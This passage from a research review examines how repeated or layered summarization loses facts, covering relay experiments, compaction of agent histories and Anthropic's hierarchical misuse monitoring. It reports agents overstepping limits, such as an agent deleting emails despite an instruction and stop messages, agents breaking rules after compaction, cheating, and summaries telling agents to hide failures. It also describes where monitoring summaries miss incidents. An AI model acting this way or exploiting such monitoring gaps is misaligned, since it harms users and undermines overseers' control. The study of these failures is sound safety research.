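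Checking a summary piece by piece can be less accurate than checking it all at once. In one test, the model checked each piece against the matching part of the novel, and the summary passed only if every piece passed. At 64,000 tokens, this lowered the older DeepSeek-v3's accuracy from 68% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers attribute the drop to errors building up across the many separate judgments. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces would pass a sound 20-piece summary only 36% of the time. GPT-5.2, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, did about as well with the pieces as with the whole text.

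Merging summaries can still help even when the whole text fits in the model's context window. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* that unsupported statements are more common towards the end of long summaries. When a small Llama model summarized 7,000-token Wikipedia texts in one pass, the last fifth of each summary scored 10.3 points lower for faithfulness than the rest. Summarizing the texts in pieces and then merging the summaries reduced the drop to 2 points. These texts are far shorter than a novel, so the result may not hold for books.

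With a longer context window, the company with 1,000 agents would still need a tree of summaries, but a smaller one. A million tokens hold about seven of its logs. If a model summarized seven logs at a time in 1,000 words, it would produce 143 summaries, which would fit into a single prompt for the final report. The line about backups would then go through two rounds of summarizing instead of four, but the first would compress its input 700-fold and the second 143-fold. The book studies give little reason to think this would be safer. Claude 2's merged summaries were about as clear when made from 93 passages as when made from three. Ou and Lapata's models matched the expert summaries better by merging than by reading in a single pass, although the single pass cut off the end of the longest books.

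## Does compressing repeatedly lose more than compressing once?

The book studies leave this question open, partly because no novel comes with a list of the facts its summary should contain. Without one, it is hard to tell how much a summary loses because it is short and how much because a model wrote it from other summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by inventing small worlds whose complete rules fit into 300 characters. Agents learned the rules by playing and passed on what they knew in notes of up to 300 characters. Compressing repeatedly lost more than compressing once for the two strongest models, but about the same amount for a weaker one.

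### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each world is a small text program. The agent reads a screen, types up to five short actions and reads the next screen, until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the attempt. Each attempt is called a *life*. The agent isn't told the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches. In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to work out the rules. Two of the lamps show the settings that the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, but only if the dials match those settings and the agent has made one further move first. The life ends after three moves without a correct completion.

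The layout, starting values and winning moves change from life to life, but the rules stay the same. A memorized route is therefore useless to the next player, and a note helps only if it states something that is true in every life. Liu broke down the rules of the 56 worlds into 323 facts, five to eight per world, and wrote a *designer's note* for each world that states all its rules within 300 characters. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without a note and in 95.8% with the designer's note, so a low score mostly reflects missing knowledge rather than clumsy play. A grading model could also check any agent's note against the list of facts and mark each fact as right, wrong or missing.

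Liu then compared four ways of carrying knowledge through eight lives.

| Condition | Who plays | What the player has from earlier lives | What the writer of each note can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | One agent for all eight lives | Everything | No notes |
| Record relay | A new agent for each life | The full record of screens and actions | No notes |
| Compaction relay | A new agent for each life | A 300-character note | The last note, the latest life and the record of every earlier life |
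| Relay | A new agent for each life | A 300-character note | The last note and the latest life |

The relay note is a rolling summary, because each version comes from the previous one and some new material. The compaction relay note is just as short, but its writer can go back to the source record.

### What the relay failed to pass on

All six models learned less in the relay than with memory. The scores for relay and memory are averages over lives five to eight.

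| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Designer's note | Share of learning lost | Lives that eight generations were worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
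| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share of learning lost is the part of a model's gain from its own history that the relay missed. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 2.36 marks more with memory than with no information, and the relay missed 0.44 of those marks, or 19%. The last column gives the life in which the memory agent reached the score of the relay's eighth agent. For four of the models, a chain of eight agents reached about the same score as one memory agent did in four lives. The chains were still improving at the end.

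Most of the loss came in worlds that took several lives to understand. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds it solved within two lives with memory, 0.62 in the 20 it solved in its third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 it solved later or never. The weaker models lost most in worlds that the strongest ones solved easily. Better models may therefore still lose information in handoffs, but on harder problems.

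### Splitting the loss into three parts

Each row in the table of conditions differs from the next in one respect, so the difference between memory and relay splits exactly:

memory − relay = (memory − record relay) + (record relay − compaction relay) + (compaction relay − relay)

The brackets show, in order, the losses from changing the agent, compressing once, and compressing repeatedly. Liu ran all four conditions with three models, testing each model on the ten worlds where it had lost the most.

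| Model | Total loss in marks | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share recovered by writing from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Changing the agent did no clear harm. A new agent given the full record played about as well as the one that had been there throughout, and somewhat better in Astra's case. Compressing the record once lowered all three models' scores by 0.7 to 0.9 marks. Compressing it repeatedly lowered the two stronger models' scores by more than that, but not Terra's. Terra was also worse at summarizing a full record.

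The percentages in the last column probably overstate the remedy's benefit a little. Astra's 82% is so high partly because its newcomers beat the original agent, which makes the total loss smaller. If we count only the two losses from compression, repetition accounts for 60% of their sum for Astra, 69% for Sol and 47% for Terra. Choosing the ten worst worlds for each model also tends to exaggerate the effect, because some relay chains will have done badly there by chance. On all 56 worlds, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks Sol lost, or 61%. On the 29 worlds that Liu tested for Astra, it recovered 0.45 of 0.54, or 83%.

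One objection is that 300 characters may be too few. Liu tried longer notes and different instructions to the writer. The next table shows Sol's average marks on its ten worst worlds. A dash means there is no figure.

| How the writer worked | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay, ordinary request | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Relay, revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
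| Relay, list what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Relay, mark what was verified and what remains unexplained | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Compaction relay, ordinary request | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

Changing the instructions barely helped, and some of the more elaborate instructions did worse than the ordinary ones. Longer notes helped a lot, up to 1,500 characters. But a writer with the full record did nearly as well in 300 characters and didn't score higher with more space. Liu suggests that a longer note partly substitutes for the record because it has space for observations as well as conclusions.

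### How much the notes kept

Graded fact by fact, Sol's relay notes stated 30% of a world's facts correctly after the first life and 50% after the fifth, then stopped improving. When a note had a fact right, the next note also had it right 89% of the time for Sol and 87% for Astra. When a fact was missing, the next note added it only 14% or 15% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, at 4% to 6% of the facts in late notes, but the next note corrected only 16% to 20% of them, even though its writer had just played another life in the same world.

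Liu concludes that a chain is poor at reaching a conclusion but good at preserving one, which overstates how well it preserves them. If Sol's notes had gained missing facts at the same 14% but never lost a correct one, the eighth note would have stated about 76% of the facts instead of 50%. This estimate is rough, since the facts that stay missing are probably the harder ones. It still suggests that an 11% loss at each handoff leaves the notes with far fewer facts, even when they keep gaining new ones.

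Access to the record improved the notes as well as the scores. Liu compared late notes by writers who had the record with ordinary relay notes on the same worlds, 12 for Sol and nine for Astra. The notes written with the record contained 47% of the facts for Sol and 54% for Astra, while the relay notes contained 24% and 40%. In Sol's ten worst worlds, about 65% of the claims in its relay notes only recorded something that had happened in a single life, and were neither true rules nor false ones.

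So repeated compression does harm in this experiment largely by losing evidence. An agent may notice that a lamp blinked just before everything stopped, but it would have to compare several lives to learn whether the blink matters. If the note leaves the blink out, the next agent can't make that comparison, however clever it is.

### A chain that learns and a tree that merges

The relay closely resembles an agent whose history is compacted repeatedly, as happened eight times in the research run of Pilditch and colleagues. It is less like the company's summary tree, because each relay agent plays in the same world as the one before and can rediscover a fact that the last note left out. Nobody in the tree will rediscover the backups once a summary leaves them out, because only log 437 mentions them. The 89% figure includes facts that agents rediscovered, so it may be too high for a tree. But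 a fact in the tree goes through only four summaries, and whoever merges them sees ten summaries side by side, whereas a relay writer sees only one earlier note.

The 60 skipped tests are more like the rules that Liu's chains failed to learn, because their pattern also appears only through comparison. The line about backups is different because readers can understand it immediately. Sol lost almost nothing in worlds it could learn immediately, but that is only slightly reassuring, because it could learn the same lesson again in every new life there.

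The worlds are also artificial and small, and Liu doesn't claim that the loss would be the same size in real work. Liu claims only that the parts of the loss can be measured and come in the same order for the models tested. Terra is an exception to that order, since it lost slightly more from compressing once. The most effective remedy depends on the small scale, because a record of eight short lives fits into a prompt, whereas the company's logs run to 100 million words.

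### Earlier chains of retelling and translation

Earlier experiments with language models resembled the children's game of telephone. They showed that small changes add up, but they had no equivalent of the compaction relay, so they couldn't compare repeated compression with a single one. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed each of 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. At every step, a fresh copy of the model received the previous version and an instruction to rephrase it without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The team ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, using six models, and used software to score every version for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

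In most cases, scores after many steps differed significantly from scores after one step. When the models were told to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's texts were less toxic than a small Llama model's after the first step, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic. Anyone who used a one-step test to pick the less toxic model for a long chain would have picked the wrong one.

To describe where the chains were heading, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line:

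final score = I + s × initial score

Here I is a constant and s measures how much the starting text still matters at the end. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point, I/(1 − s), which the paper calls an *attractor*, with a strength of 1 − s. If s is 0.25, for example, a text that starts eight points above the attractor ends two points above it. Every combination had an attractor by this definition, but almost any fading of the original is enough to meet it. The strengths are more useful. The pull toward the attractor was strongest when continuing a text and weakest when rephrasing one, which is mildly encouraging for summaries, since summarizing a text allows much less freedom than continuing a story.

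None of those scores measures whether a text is still true. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had two small models, from the Llama and Mistral families, translate English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. The passages came from three collections, with 150 from each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how much of each version the original supported, on a scale from 0 to 1.

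How fast scores fell depended heavily on the language and the model. The average loss per round ranged from 0.004, for Llama translating news through French, to 0.040, for Mistral translating book summaries through Thai. These figures are best read as relative speeds, because a score that starts near 1 can't fall by 0.04 a hundred times. Chains that mixed several languages and models declined almost as fast as Mistral's chains through Thai. Their scores had fallen to between 0.05 and 0.08 by round 10 and were 0.04 by round 100, so nearly all the damage came in the first 10 rounds, or 30 to 50 translations. In one chain through Thai, a news item was originally about a lorry driver fined for dropping a load of slabs that wrecked a passing car. By round 100, it had become a story about a small car receiving compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

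Nobody asked these models to shorten anything, so rewriting can distort a text even without compression. When Mohamed and colleagues made Llama's choice of words almost free of randomness, the score for translations through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the loss. Liu's instructions probably made so little difference because no instruction can help a writer record a rule it hasn't worked out, whereas a translator only has to keep what is already in the text. The translation results also come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026, so a current model would probably do much better.

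### Why a chain might drift toward what its members expect

A theory called *iterated learning* offers an explanation for this kind of drift. It began as a model of how languages change when each generation learns from the last. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out the mathematics for learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a *prior*, P(h), the probability it gives each hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it updates these probabilities to P(h|d). It then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability P(h|d), and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

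If every learner has the same prior, the chain ends up reflecting that prior, almost regardless of the data it started with. The proof that the chain stays there once it arrives is short. Suppose the hypotheses of one generation already follow the prior. The data they produce then have the probability P(d), which is the sum of P(d|h)P(h) over all hypotheses. The chance that the next learner picks a particular h is

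Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h)

where the sums run over all possible data. The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all the data that h could produce add up to 1. In all but a few special cases, chains that start elsewhere move closer to the prior with every generation. The intuitive reason is that the original data enter the chain only once, while the learners' expectations affect every step.

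The paper illustrates this with a choice between two languages, and the same arithmetic applies to the company's backups. Suppose backups restart by themselves 95% of the time, and every summarizer knows this. Each summary states its writer's conclusion, but 1% of the time a slip reverses it. A summarizer that reads "backups are off" should then assign a 16% chance to a slip, because backups rarely stay off. Suppose the backups really are off, and each summarizer picks its conclusion in proportion to the probabilities. After four handoffs, the chance that the conclusion is still correct is 48%, and it falls toward 5% with more handoffs. With slips alone it would be about 96%, so most of the loss comes from summarizers reasonably doubting a report that is true but unlikely.

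This result depends on how the summarizers choose. Griffiths and Kalish also studied learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis. In the backup example, these learners would believe the report, and the truth would survive four handoffs 96% of the time. But if slips happened 10% of the time, the first reader would dismiss the report as a slip, and the information that backups were disabled would be lost immediately.

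The amount of information in each handoff also matters. If slips in the example happened only 0.1% of the time, the truth would survive four handoffs 92% of the time, even with learners that pick in proportion to the probabilities. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013) proved a more general version in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, showing that when learners estimate a quantity, drift is slower the more observations each one passes on. They also tested this with people learning how one quantity depends on another. People tend to expect both quantities to rise together, but the first person in each chain saw one fall as the other rose. When each person learned from four observations, all five chains flipped to the expected pattern within ten generations. With 40 observations, only two of the five chains flipped within eleven generations.

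### Testing the theory on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran the most direct test in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age below the prediction and gave it to GPT-4 as the next man's age. They did the same for other quantities, running 100 chains of 12 steps for each. The answers settled into a stable pattern after one to eleven steps, depending on the question, and the pattern looked much like the priors that earlier studies had found in people. This fits the theory well, but each step passed on very little information, such as one number or ten coin flips. A 1,000-word summary carries far more information, so it should drift more slowly.

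Language models may not follow Bayes' rule, but the theory may not require it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which learners that don't use Bayes' rule drift in a similar way, because they too learn imperfectly and imperfectly reproduce what they learned. The attractors in the retelling chains are consistent with this, although Perez and colleagues avoid assuming that language models have priors as people do. Some of the translation chains lost nearly all of the original content, but it is less clear that they fit, because Mohamed and colleagues didn't measure whether the texts moved toward anything the models expected.

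In Liu's relay, scores kept rising and wrong statements stayed rare. The simplest version of the theory predicts that the agents would eventually fall back on what they expected before anyone had played, and score about as well as an agent with no information. The likely reason for the difference is that every agent also learned from playing a life of its own, whereas that version of the theory assumes that each learner's only evidence is what the previous learner passes on.

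Whalen, Maurits and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony*, studied chains with both sources of information. Each participant saw a machine test some of eight blocks and received the previous participant's complete answer, but not the reasons for it, then sorted the blocks into two groups. Where people saw only two or four tests, accuracy improved over the first few generations and then leveled off, as the paper's model had predicted. The share of facts in Liu's notes also rose, to half, and then stayed there. In the theory, learners who pass on a probability for every hypothesis do as well as if they had passed on all the evidence so far. Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, also found that knowledge builds up when learners can tell one another how plausible different hypotheses are.

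The request to list what is confirmed, ruled out and open didn't help Sol, though that finding might seem to recommend it. The list may have been too long for the space. Another possible reason is that an agent in Liu's worlds has to think of the right rule before it can report how plausible the rule is, whereas the learners in the mathematical models start with every hypothesis and only have to weigh them.

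## Which facts do summarizers leave out?

Studies from 2026 found that when a model compacts an agent's history, the summary usually keeps the goal and the progress toward it but often loses the user's rules about how to do the work. Such a rule may appear only once in the history, like the line about backups.

### An agent that stopped asking first

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting emails in bulk. It continued while she typed messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer that hosted it. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

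Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that compaction lost her instruction. This is plausible, but a leftover instruction to be proactive may also have contributed. She had tried to remove all such instructions, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her wondering whether she had missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails. They told an agent to suggest deletions but not to act without the user's approval. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. When its history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model replaced the history with a summary. A scripted user then told the agent to carry on, but never approved a deletion. The researchers continued from each of 20 summaries five times,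 with slightly different wording. The agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, even though the summarizer's template had a section for the user's constraints and preferences. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions, but in only two of the 25 where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the missing rule explains much of the problem but not all of it. In one session, the agent asked for confirmation and deleted emails at the same time.

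### What makes a rule easier to lose

Wang and colleagues call such a rule a *side constraint*, meaning an instruction that stays in force as the work continues and governs how the agent does it. Without the constraint, the goal is the same, but more ways of reaching it seem acceptable. For a larger test, they wrote 15 side constraints and inserted them one at a time near the start of long histories of chats, tool use and web research. On average, 17% of the constraints survived compaction.

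That average covers very different results. Two of the methods it includes, one of which keeps only the last five turns, don't write summaries and kept almost none of the constraints. Without them, the average would be about 23%. With one set of instructions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in the research histories but only 7% in the chats. The researchers had built each chat history from many separate conversations, so a summarizer might have treated an early instruction as out of date.

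They therefore also tested the methods on 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, using the records of the coding agents that had worked on those requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. This test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini, so stronger models might do better.

Summaries of longer histories lost more constraints, especially constraints near the beginning. The table shows how many survived when gpt-oss-120b summarized the tool-use histories.

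| Position of the constraint | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| End | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think a fact's distance from the request for a summary matters, because that request comes right after the history. Competition for space probably matters too, since summaries grow much less than their input. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, gave four models inputs of 2,000 to 96,000 tokens. The longest input was 48 times as long as the shortest, but the average summary was only about three times as long. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference. They also had each model summarize the same history ten times. The content varied between attempts, generally more for longer histories, so whether a particular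 line is kept depends partly on luck.

Users can make summarizers a little more likely to keep a constraint. In tests by Wang and colleagues, repeating the constraint helped, but most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions. Calling it important raised one summarizer's retention from 24% to 38%. Telling the summarizer to preserve all lasting constraints helped more. It raised retention in the chats from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another, though most constraints were still lost.

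A separate extractor worked far better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attached to the summary unchanged. The list contained over 90% of the constraints for each of the three kinds of history. When the researchers asked the agent to choose between obeying and breaking the constraint, it chose correctly about 54% of the time without the list, barely better than guessing, and at least 93% of the time with it.

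Extraction is easier than summarizing because the extractor reads one message at a time, looks for one kind of statement, and doesn't have to weigh a constraint against everything else in the history. Incidents that must be reported could also be extracted and sent to the overseer separately. But an incident can appear anywhere in an agent's commands and results, and somebody would have to describe in advance what counts as one.

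### Goals survive better than rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) compared rules with other kinds of instruction in 44 real coding sessions where a model had compacted the history. Claude Sonnet 5 picked out 269 instructions that users had given before the compaction, judged whether the next summary preserved each one, and sorted them into categories. The table shows the three categories most relevant here.

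| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |
| All instructions | | 19% |

Instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were about six times as likely to disappear as descriptions of what to build. The samples were fairly small, with 39 instructions about how to work and 96 about what to build. With a second AI judge, from another company, the overall loss rate was higher (24.5%) but the broad pattern was the same.

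These summaries kept 81% of instructions, while the constraints in the other study had an average survival rate of 17%. Part of the gap may arise because Wang and colleagues mostly used weaker models, and their constraints often had little to do with the surrounding text. Salle and colleagues also counted descriptions of the product, which a summary of unfinished work can hardly avoid mentioning. Neither figure is a general survival rate for important facts, and the difference between kinds of instruction is more informative than either average.

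Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and later summaries dropped more. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

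Salle and colleagues suggest that models keep what they need to continue the task, and that an agent can continue without the rules, although it needs them to continue correctly. A summarizer with this bias can also lose facts that the task depends on. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for a first name. It had partly verified Tom and still had to check Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. A summarizer may treat an unfinished item as more useful than one that is nearly settled. Omissions made up about 90% of the compaction failures in that study.

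Compaction can add rules as well as lose them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries it tested contained a restriction that nobody had set, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a permission that nobody had given. These rates may be too low, because AI readers checked only the summaries that an automatic filter had picked out.

### Why success on the task can hide the loss

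Salle and colleagues also varied how full an agent's history could get before it was compacted. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest limit and twice at the highest, yet its scores on long research and programming tasks hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6's scores hardly changed either. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when it compacted more often.

The likely reason is that these benchmarks give the agent a fixed goal and let it save its work in files. After compaction, the agent can reread the files and recover most of what it needs. It can't recover the rules this way, because they appeared only in the original prompt. An ordinary score doesn't reveal the loss, since a program can pass its tests even if the agent copied it.

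It is less clear how often a missing rule leads an agent to break it. In the programming tasks, agents broke a rule 0.6% of the time after a summary dropped it and 0.3% of the time after a summary kept it, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the rules in 12 runs, in 10 of them before any compaction. Salle and colleagues point out that the cheating could also cause the omission, because an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate the rule against it. If so, a summary would be most likely to omit a rule when the overseer most needed to see it.

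In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave each agent a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, then other work, and finally a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Seven models attempted nine such tasks three times each, making 189 attempts per condition. Agents with the full history never broke the rule, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of attempts. When agents had never been given the rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of attempts.

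Agents broke the rule more often when the summary left it out. Three AI judges checked the summaries from 81 of the attempts after compaction, and a majority found the rule in only 18. None of the agents with those 18 summaries broke the rule, whereas 40% of the other 63 did. Chen also removed the rule from a summary by hand, and GLM-5.1 then broke it 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back, GLM-5.1 never broke it.

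How often a model broke the rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model read it. On five of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A careful overseer would have the same problem, because reading a summary closely doesn't reveal a rule that was left out.

Chen's violation rates are much higher than those of Salle and colleagues, but the results are compatible because a missing rule can be harmless for a long time before it becomes relevant. Each of Chen's agents received a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas half of the dropped instructions in the real coding sessions never became relevant again.

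As Chen reduced the word limit from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. In the company's tree, each log gets 100 words at level 2 and 10 at level 3. The comparison is only rough, because Chen's histories were much shorter than the company's logs and each contained only one rule of interest.

The type of rule mattered too. Compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to violate safety norms even when nobody has given them a rule, so they may behave well after a summary has dropped it. The smaller increase therefore doesn't show that summaries kept the safety norms better, and a test that uses only such norms could make compaction look safer than it is.

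### Would a report for an overseer have the same gaps?

All these summaries were meant to help an agent continue its work. An overseer's report has a different purpose, so it might omit different things. A model told to look for trouble might well keep "backups disabled, not checked" and cut the list of finished jobs. It might also report so many minor problems that the serious ones get lost. The compaction studies don't show which is more likely. They also mainly measured whether instructions survive, not whether reports of incidents do.

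Leaving an instruction out of a summary could still mislead the overseer. Suppose the company had told the agent in log 437 to leave the backups on. A summary that mentioned the pause in backups but not the instruction would make the pause look like a routine part of the move. The overseer would need both facts to recognize that the agent disobeyed.

Some reports for overseers may start from compaction summaries, which agents write for themselves. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* cites an OpenAI report on summaries that contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI's checks flagged 2.15% of one model's compaction summaries during training and 0.27% of another's. OpenAI says better grading later lowered the rate. Such instructions would affect the agent's later work and what a reader could learn from its log.

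Omissions are also easier to detect in compaction than in oversight. Chen and colleagues' *Slipstream* system lets the agent continue from its full history while another model writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in its next few steps. In their tests, at least 88% of the errors first showed up within three steps. In oversight, a missing line about backups might not affect what the overseer does until much later.

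The closest tests of summaries written for people looking for trouble come from other fields, and none measures how often a serious incident planted in agent logs reaches the final report. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a patient whose systolic blood pressure reached 177, above the study's limit of 140. The AI summary stated that blood pressure had "remained within normal limits". This example was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. The paper suggests that missed abnormalities may be a bigger danger in this setting than invented ones. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites similar work on computer security, which found that fully automated incident summaries often omitted key details and that summaries with human involvement were more reliable.

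Human reviewers catch only some of these omissions. *CARE* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians checking AI-written medical summaries caught about half of the omissions. When a tool marked likely omissions, the clinicians found 60% themselves, and 79% were found by either the clinicians or the tool. The reviews took no longer. But a tool like this needs the original material, which a reviewer higher in a summary tree may not have.

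The closest test of whether summarizers leave out minority findings used public opinion. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), AI models summarized 1,000 people's answers to a question about tariffs and another about how AI changes life. The participants said whether they considered their own view a minority one. Every model's summaries represented minority views less well than other views.

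Some of that gap may be reasonable, since a short summary of public opinion should probably give more space to common views. But frequency is a poor guide to importance in agent logs, where only one agent may have done something serious, such as switching off the backups.

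## How well do layered summaries work for monitoring AI systems in use?

Anthropic summarizes people's use of its Claude models in layers to find misuse, and by 2026 it was doing something similar with its own agents. Its staff have found that summaries of single interactions are usually accurate. There is much less evidence about what the upper level misses. In at least two incidents, a lower level flagged a problem that the level above did not pass on to researchers.

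### From one interaction to one user

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors this ability for misuse. A user who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a *click farm*, which fakes clicks to defraud advertising systems. Companies usually monitor for misuse with a *classifier*, a model that scores each interaction for harm, but a score for one click can't distinguish these two users.

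Anthropic's system has four steps:

1. A model summarizes each interaction, meaning everything Claude received and its response. That can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the *interaction summary* is a few hundred tokens long. It records what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This breaks the activity down by type, assesses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
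3. The model also assigns the activity to a harm tier, using written definitions and examples. Its instructions tell it to flag obviously harmful activity even if no definition covers it.
4. Staff read the usage summaries that look worrying. If a reviewer agrees that the user may be breaking the rules, the reviewer reads the cited interactions and a random sample of prompts. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

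The open-ended instruction in step 3 led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the definitions didn't explicitly cover. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst misuse it found was a few cases of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

These summarizers have an easier job than the ones in the company's tree, because the reader's goal, finding misuse, is known in advance. The citations also let a reviewer go straight from the top summary to the original interaction.

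### Patterns that appear only in bulk

Reading hundreds of summaries together could also help with patterns like the skipped tests. A model merging 300 of the company's summaries at a time, instead of ten, would have about 18 of the skipped tests in its input, as long as the first summaries mentioned them. Almost any summary of a click farm interaction would mention the click, because it is the main event. But a skipped test is a side detail in a long log, so all 300 summaries could leave it out.

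With a fan-in of 300, though, a 1,000-word usage summary has only about three words for each interaction. That is enough to describe a click farm, since one sentence can cover 200 identical clicks. But the summary may leave out a single odd interaction because it also has to cover everything else the user did.

### What the accuracy ratings cover

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team tested the interaction summaries by comparing them with the original prompts and responses. Some came from real use and others from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to misuse a model to test its defenses. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete, answering "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no". They gave at least 96% of the summaries "mostly" or better for accuracy, and 98% for completeness. But "mostly" allows minor deficiencies,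 so these figures show how many summaries were good enough for judging harm, not how many were flawless. They also cover only one level of summary, whereas a fact in the company's tree has to get through four.

The raters, like the labelers in Wu and colleagues' book experiment, judged one step at a time, so they couldn't see which details would matter once hundreds of interactions were side by side.

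Usage summaries are harder to check because they contain broader inferences, as Sumers and colleagues acknowledge. As part of their work, reviewers opened the originals when a usage summary pointed to a possible violation, and they found that these summaries described users' activity very reliably. This is decent evidence that the system doesn't invent patterns, but weak evidence about what it misses, because reviewers had no reason to open the originals when a summary looked harmless.

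The team also measured the harm tiers by *precision*, the share of flagged users who were doing harm, and *recall*, the share of harmful users whom the system flagged. It compared the tiers with the reviewers' judgments, which can overstate recall. Suppose 100 users are doing harm, the system flags 60 of them, and reviewers look only at flagged users. The measured recall would be 100%, although the true figure is 60%. The random sample of prompts doesn't solve this, because reviewers sample prompts only from users who already look suspicious.

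### Grouping conversations from many users

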